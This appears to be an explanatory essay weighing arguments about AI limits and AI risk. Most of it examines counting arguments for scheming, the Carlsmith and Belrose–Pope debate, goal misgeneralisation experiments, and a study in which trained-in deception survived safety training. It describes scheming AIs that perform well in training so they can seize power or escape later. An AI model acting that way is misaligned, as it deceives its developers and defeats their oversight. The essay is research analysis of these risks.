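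Abstaining can reduce a model's errors, but it also leaves questions unanswered. When OpenAI tested two of its models on short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The other model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong.

### The argument from changing environments

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that representational capacity isn't what limits AI, but argue that AGI is impossible because human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs.

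A gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round illustrates the difference between average and typical outcomes. The average wealth over all players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a typical player has about 0.5% of the starting amount left.

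The usual guarantees of generalisation assume that new data will come from the same source as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that this assumption always fails in a non-ergodic environment, so good results on past data can't guarantee good results later. Their argument would apply equally to a network with any number of parameters or possible states, because it concerns only whether the future resembles the past.

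A non-ergodic process can still be predictable. If someone tosses a coin once and then announces the same result every day, any one run is all heads or all tails, while the average over all possible runs is half heads. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet anyone can predict it perfectly after the first day. An ergodic process can also be unpredictable, as daily tosses of a fair coin are. Even in the gamble, a learner could work out the two multipliers by watching a few rounds. Landgrebe and Smith say that such simple examples don't carry over to complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns, and they would need to show that the environment has too few for a machine to learn from.

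Lacking a statistical guarantee of success also doesn't mean that a system will fail. People too have only past experience to go on, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain, which they regard as entirely physical, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. So at least one physical system can cope with such environments, and the lack of a guarantee can't by itself rule out another.

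Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could obtain an adequate model of the brain. An exact simulation, for example, would require the initial state of about 10^26 particles. But a machine might behave intelligently without copying a particular brain, just as weather forecasts can be useful without tracking every molecule of air. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to an earlier book of theirs, similarly argues that they show at most that perfect models are impractical with current mathematics, and that AGI may not need them.

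Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs on which Kimi K2.5 scored about 77%. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests the solutions were in their training data. Flawed tests make scores too low and training on the solutions makes them too high, so the 77% is weak evidence either way. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

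### Tests from 2026

New mathematical proofs avoid some of these problems, because the solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data and a computer can check it. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues that settling open mathematical questions is inherently difficult. That may be true in general, but it doesn't determine which particular questions AI can settle.

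By late 2026, AI had settled several open problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Their proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A mathematician disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) describes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. An AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Proof checkers have verified both results.

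These proofs refute the claim that bounded computation per token prevents agents from doing long, exact reasoning. They don't contradict the theorem about a single pass, because the Navier–Stokes effort used far more computation than one pass. Its running time added up to about 100 years for a single agent.

The proofs also count against a prediction by Landgrebe and Smith. They expect tests with constantly renewed data to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A proof of an open problem is such a sequence. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, which explicit rules can describe, and that their thesis concerns complex systems. That reply would protect their thesis, but they would have to limit the prediction to complex systems.

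Paid freelance work is closer to the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often reviewers judged the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for its newest model. That model still fell short on most projects, and the index isn't the constantly renewed test that Landgrebe and Smith call for. But a sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can handle only what they have already seen.

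## Arguments from the number of possible AI goals

People also use counts of possible goals to predict what an AI system will try to do. Training only tests how a system behaves on the training examples, and systems with different goals can behave identically on those examples. They argue that if far more possible goals are harmful than harmless, training is likely to produce a harmful one.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the best-known argument of this kind. A scheming AI understands how its developers are training it, and performs well so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will do well, but so will one that wants to fill the world with paperclips, if it realises that collecting coins now will stop its developers from changing its goal. The counting argument runs as follows:

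1. To perform well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins or getting reward.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals could motivate scheming, provided that scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. In this sense, more of the possible models that perform well are schemers.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

### The strict and hazy versions

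Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. It depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any model that performs well, but training might favour one class of models over another. Similarly, in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone may still choose a Mexican restaurant because they prefer the food.

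Even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, the ratio might not matter. If each step of gradient descent could halve that ratio, 100 steps would be enough to cancel it, and a large training run may take more than a million. But the halving would require some difference between schemers and other models, and both may get equally high rewards in training. Carlsmith suggests that one difference is the extra reasoning schemers have to do about training and about when to act. Developers could make this reasoning a greater disadvantage, for example by giving models less time to think.

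Carlsmith is persuaded by the hazy counting argument. On this argument, a model could become a schemer and still get high reward in "lots of ways", so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think that training avoids it. This version doesn't give every goal the same probability, and Carlsmith admits that it is informal. Based on all his arguments together, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and was trained with ordinary methods.

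### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that large networks always overfit. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so more of the functions that fit the training data overfit than generalise. By the counting argument, training should therefore produce a network that overfits.

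One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to all 992. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalise to new problems.

Networks can compute the bad functions, even though ordinary training doesn't lead to them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to get the training examples right and certain other examples wrong. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad weight settings were close to the one it found.

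Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%. They think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, since a hazy argument about overfitting would also have been wrong. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

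The parallel is a convincing objection to the strict argument, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%, because removing a reason to expect scheming doesn't provide a reason to rule it out. Belrose and Pope give reasons of the second kind only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape.

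### Carlsmith's reply

In his reply, Carlsmith accepted that hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, but he didn't think this was unreasonable before anyone had evidence. Suppose Bob lives in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he played golf. Guessing from the numbers that he went to a cinema would have been wrong, but that is little evidence about whether he later ate at one of the city's 1,000 Chinese restaurants or 100 Mexican ones.

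The absence of overfitting would count against scheming if networks generalise because training favours some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asked what that property could be. It can't simply be consistent behaviour on old and new data, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. It could be simplicity, but some people argue that simplicity favours schemers because their goals can be very simple.

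He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems sensible to give each person a low probability of guilt. Anyone who proposes a rule that allows this but forbids counting goals needs to explain why the two cases differ.

Belrose and Pope's possible explanation is that an AI may contain no separate goal for training to select. They regard a goal as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, so a list of goals would not be a list of things that training selects from. Carlsmith replied that people's goals help explain what they do. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans in a similar way could have goals in the same sense.

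Carlsmith also pointed out that his report gives other arguments for expecting scheming, based on the path training takes. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands its situation, and begin scheming once it does. Counting plays some part in these arguments, but refuting the counting argument doesn't refute them.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made an earlier version of the counting argument, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions. Suppose a program is a string of 1,000 bits and the rule for addition takes up 100 of them. The other 900 can be anything, so at least 2^900 programs add correctly. If a table of the training answers takes up 600 bits, only 400 are left, so about 2^400 programs memorise, however they answer new problems. Programs that add therefore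 outnumber programs that memorise by about 2^500 to one. This count correctly predicts generalisation, and it resembles the finding that simple functions take up more volume than complex ones in networks with random weights.

The same method can be applied to goals. Suppose an honest program needs g bits to specify the intended goal. A scheming program can fill those bits at random, because almost any goal will do, but it needs another s bits for its reasoning about training. The number of scheming programs for each honest one is then

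2^(g − s)

If g is 50 and s is 20, there are about a billion schemers for each honest program, and swapping the two values reverses the ratio.

Nobody has measured either number. Carlsmith's report gives a reason to think g may be small. A capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values whether or not it schemes, so an honest goal may only have to refer to a concept the model already has. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that s may be small too, because a powerful AI would already be able to plan and deceive.

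Belrose saw no reason to think that arguments about programs apply to neural networks. For a network, the relevant quantity is closer to the volume of weight settings that produce a schemer, which nobody knows how to estimate. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight argument. He said the mathematics helps avoid mistakes in reasoning about counts but can't confirm the assumptions.

### Whether engineers solved overfitting

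Another reply is that modern networks avoid overfitting because engineers worked for years to prevent it. If so, Belrose and Pope are comparing a solved problem with one that nobody yet knows how to solve, and the first attempts to train advanced AI could go wrong as early networks did.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments count against part of this reply, because their image classifiers still generalised fairly well with the usual measures against overfitting turned off. But engineers also chose the architectures and training methods, largely for how well they did on held-out examples. An overfitted network fails that check, so its developers can see the problem and try something else, whereas a schemer would pass whenever it recognised the test. Success against overfitting is therefore weaker evidence about scheming than about failures that show up in ordinary tests.

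### Bertrand's paradox

Comparing the number of good and bad goals requires a measure, a rule for deciding what share of the total each set of goals takes up. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so counting them isn't possible. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 how much the choice of measure can matter.

Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

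| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick both endpoints at random on the circle | If one endpoint is at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | The point must be in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
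| Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle | The midpoint must be inside a smaller circle with half the radius | 1/4 |

All three methods spread the probability evenly, but over different things. The word "random" isn't enough to decide between them.

An essay from May 2026 applies the paradox to AI goals. A list of goals simplifies a complicated system, and the share of the list that seems friendly depends on how one simplifies it. The essay compares this to the Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, although Africa is about 14 times larger. Its author still thinks counting arguments are some reason for uncertainty about the goals of future AI, but not for confidence that those goals will be harmful.

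One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable measure. A measure would make them common only if it included a lot of specific information about human wishes. This is a fair objection, because Bertrand's paradox doesn't show that every conclusion depends on the measure. Its three answers differ by at most a factor of two. If every plausible measure made friendly goals as rare as one in a billion, the choice of measure would hardly matter.

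But training adds this kind of specific information. The essayist compared AI to animals. Most possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution often produces legs because they are useful. So the rarity of friendly goals before training doesn't determine how likely they are afterwards. The commenter accepted that the outcome depends mostly on the details of training. Purely as an illustration, the commenter suggested that a random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, that training on human text might raise this to about 20%, and that further training might raise it to 50%.

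A more careful version of the rejoinder counts only the goals that fit the training data and gives more weight to those that networks are more likely to learn. Its proponents still conclude that most of the weight falls on goals nobody wants. Critics ask why the same reasoning doesn't rule out the many cases where networks generalise as intended. For example, language models trained to follow instructions using almost entirely English examples can also follow instructions in other languages.

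### Mind design space

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, has often written about the size of "mind design space", the set of all possible minds. In 2008 he considered every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Each of these roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds is a possible counterexample to a claim about all of them, and a possible example to support a claim that at least one has some property.

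This passage is about what is possible. A large number of cases doesn't prove that any of them has a given property, because the property may be impossible. For example, no whole number is both even and odd, however many we check. But a single possible exception is enough to refute the idea that every intelligent mind must be kind, and this refutation doesn't require assuming that developers pick minds at random.

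Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that later passages do assume a random draw. One warns about a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function", meaning that chance determines how much it values each outcome. Another says that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". In Gyges's view, Yudkowsky and his supporters make this strong claim but retreat to the weaker claim about what is possible when challenged.

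Gyges compares the strong claim to a creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution would be very unlikely to produce the protein for green colour vision from scratch, but that protein is about 96% similar to the one for red, so a few changes to an existing protein are enough to produce it. AI developers also start from existing models and data that people produced.

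The warning about a random utility function describes what would happen if a goal were random, which doesn't imply that trained AIs will have random goals. The statement that training won't help is a prediction about training, so it needs more support than the fact that hostile minds are possible. That support could come without assuming that goals are drawn at random, since training might consistently favour goals that fit the data but differ from what the developers want.

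Online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a reason of this kind: "there are many ways to perform well in training". But the prediction depends on which of those ways training favours, not on how many there are. Training on human data doesn't ensure that an AI will have good goals either, since the data also contains examples of cruelty and deceit. Gyges accepts that careless developers could build a dangerous AI, but objects to the claim that this is inevitable.

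### Whether safe networks have measure zero

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that safe networks have measure zero among all weight settings. A set has measure zero if its total volume is zero, as a line has zero area in a plane. A random draw from a continuous distribution has zero chance of landing in such a set, even if the set contains infinitely many points.

The proof defines a ReLU network's safety margin as the distance from the inputs to the nearest boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. A network counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao argues that a tiny change to the weights can always push the margin below ε, so safe weight settings can't fill any volume.

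This is true only for networks whose margin is exactly ε. According to the proof, the margin changes continuously with the weights, so a network with a margin of 2ε stays above ε if its weights change by a small enough amount. For example, suppose a network acts only if its output is positive, its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output bias is −10 and its other weights are close to zero. It never acts, even after small changes to its weights. If doing nothing is safe, the safe settings include a region with positive volume.

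Yao also counts functions. There are 2^(2^m) Boolean functions of m inputs, so if only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 2^(2^m). But Yao's example of a safe function is the one that always outputs 0, and as described earlier, a threshold unit with random weights computes that function far more often than 1 time in 2^(2^m). So the count of functions gives the wrong probability even for random weights.

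According to another theorem, training will almost never reach the safe set. The theorem assumes that this set has at least two fewer dimensions than the space of weights, and that training paths don't meet sets of that kind. The second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It also doesn't describe gradient descent when the loss leads it towards such a set. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂² is zero at a single point in the plane. A random draw will almost certainly miss that point, but gradient descent starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1 gets within a billionth of it in 100 steps.

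Any one trained network is a single point in the space of weights, so before training, its exact weights had probability zero (measure zero) under a continuous distribution. Measure zero therefore can't mean that training will never produce a network, because that would rule out every network that exists.

Developers only need a network that is safe enough, and the volume of such networks can be positive even if the set of perfectly safe networks has measure zero, just as a disc around a point has area although the point has none. Yao tries to extend the result to networks with a small error, but the proof is wrong because it relies on the networks with an error of at most ε being a subset of those with a smaller error, when the first set contains the second.

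The paper's own experiment also found safe systems by random sampling. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% had a probability of harm below the chosen limit of 1%, so guess and check would need about 270 attempts on average to find one. The safe set in this experiment therefore didn't have measure zero, although the test was too simple to show how common safe AI systems are.

### Which goals agents learn

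Training can leave an agent's goal undetermined even if every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to answer questions. If the engineer is right about every training question, the agent could learn to give either the correct answer or the answer the engineer would give. Both goals are optimal in training, but they lead to different answers on questions the engineer would get wrong. The paper proves that this kind of ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen, but experiments can measure it.

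The standard example comes from a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, rewarding it only when it did. In training, the coin was at the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, and kept going there when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem.

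Counting possible goals would have been a poor way to predict either result. A huge number of strange goals fit each set of levels, but the agent learned a simple goal close to the intended one in the original levels and learned to collect the coin in the mixed levels. But this agent was far too simple to scheme. A schemer would also collect the coin in the mixed levels, so adding them wouldn't reveal its goal.

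*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested how the choice of training levels and training method affects the goal an agent learns. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a similar one. In two games about a mouse finding cheese, every method did well on the levels that didn't distinguish the goals, whatever that share was, so good results on those levels were no evidence that the agent had the right goal. In a third game, where the mouse needed keys to open chests, some agents collected more keys than there were chests within reach, which suggests that they had learned to value the keys themselves.

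Other researchers have tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained to pursue one object, or first one and then another, and measures which objects they preferred afterwards. A model with only a few parameters, inspired by theories of how animals learn associations, fitted these preferences well. The environments were deliberately simple, and nobody has shown that the same model works for large AI systems.

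Experiments on scheming itself have mostly examined whether it would survive further training. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively, then gave them ordinary safety training. The deception disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. Hubinger took this as strong evidence against the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. Critics replied that the researchers had put the deception there themselves, and that training might affect deception differently if a model had developed it in pursuit of its own goal. Hubinger agreed that the experiment hadn't shown deception arising naturally.
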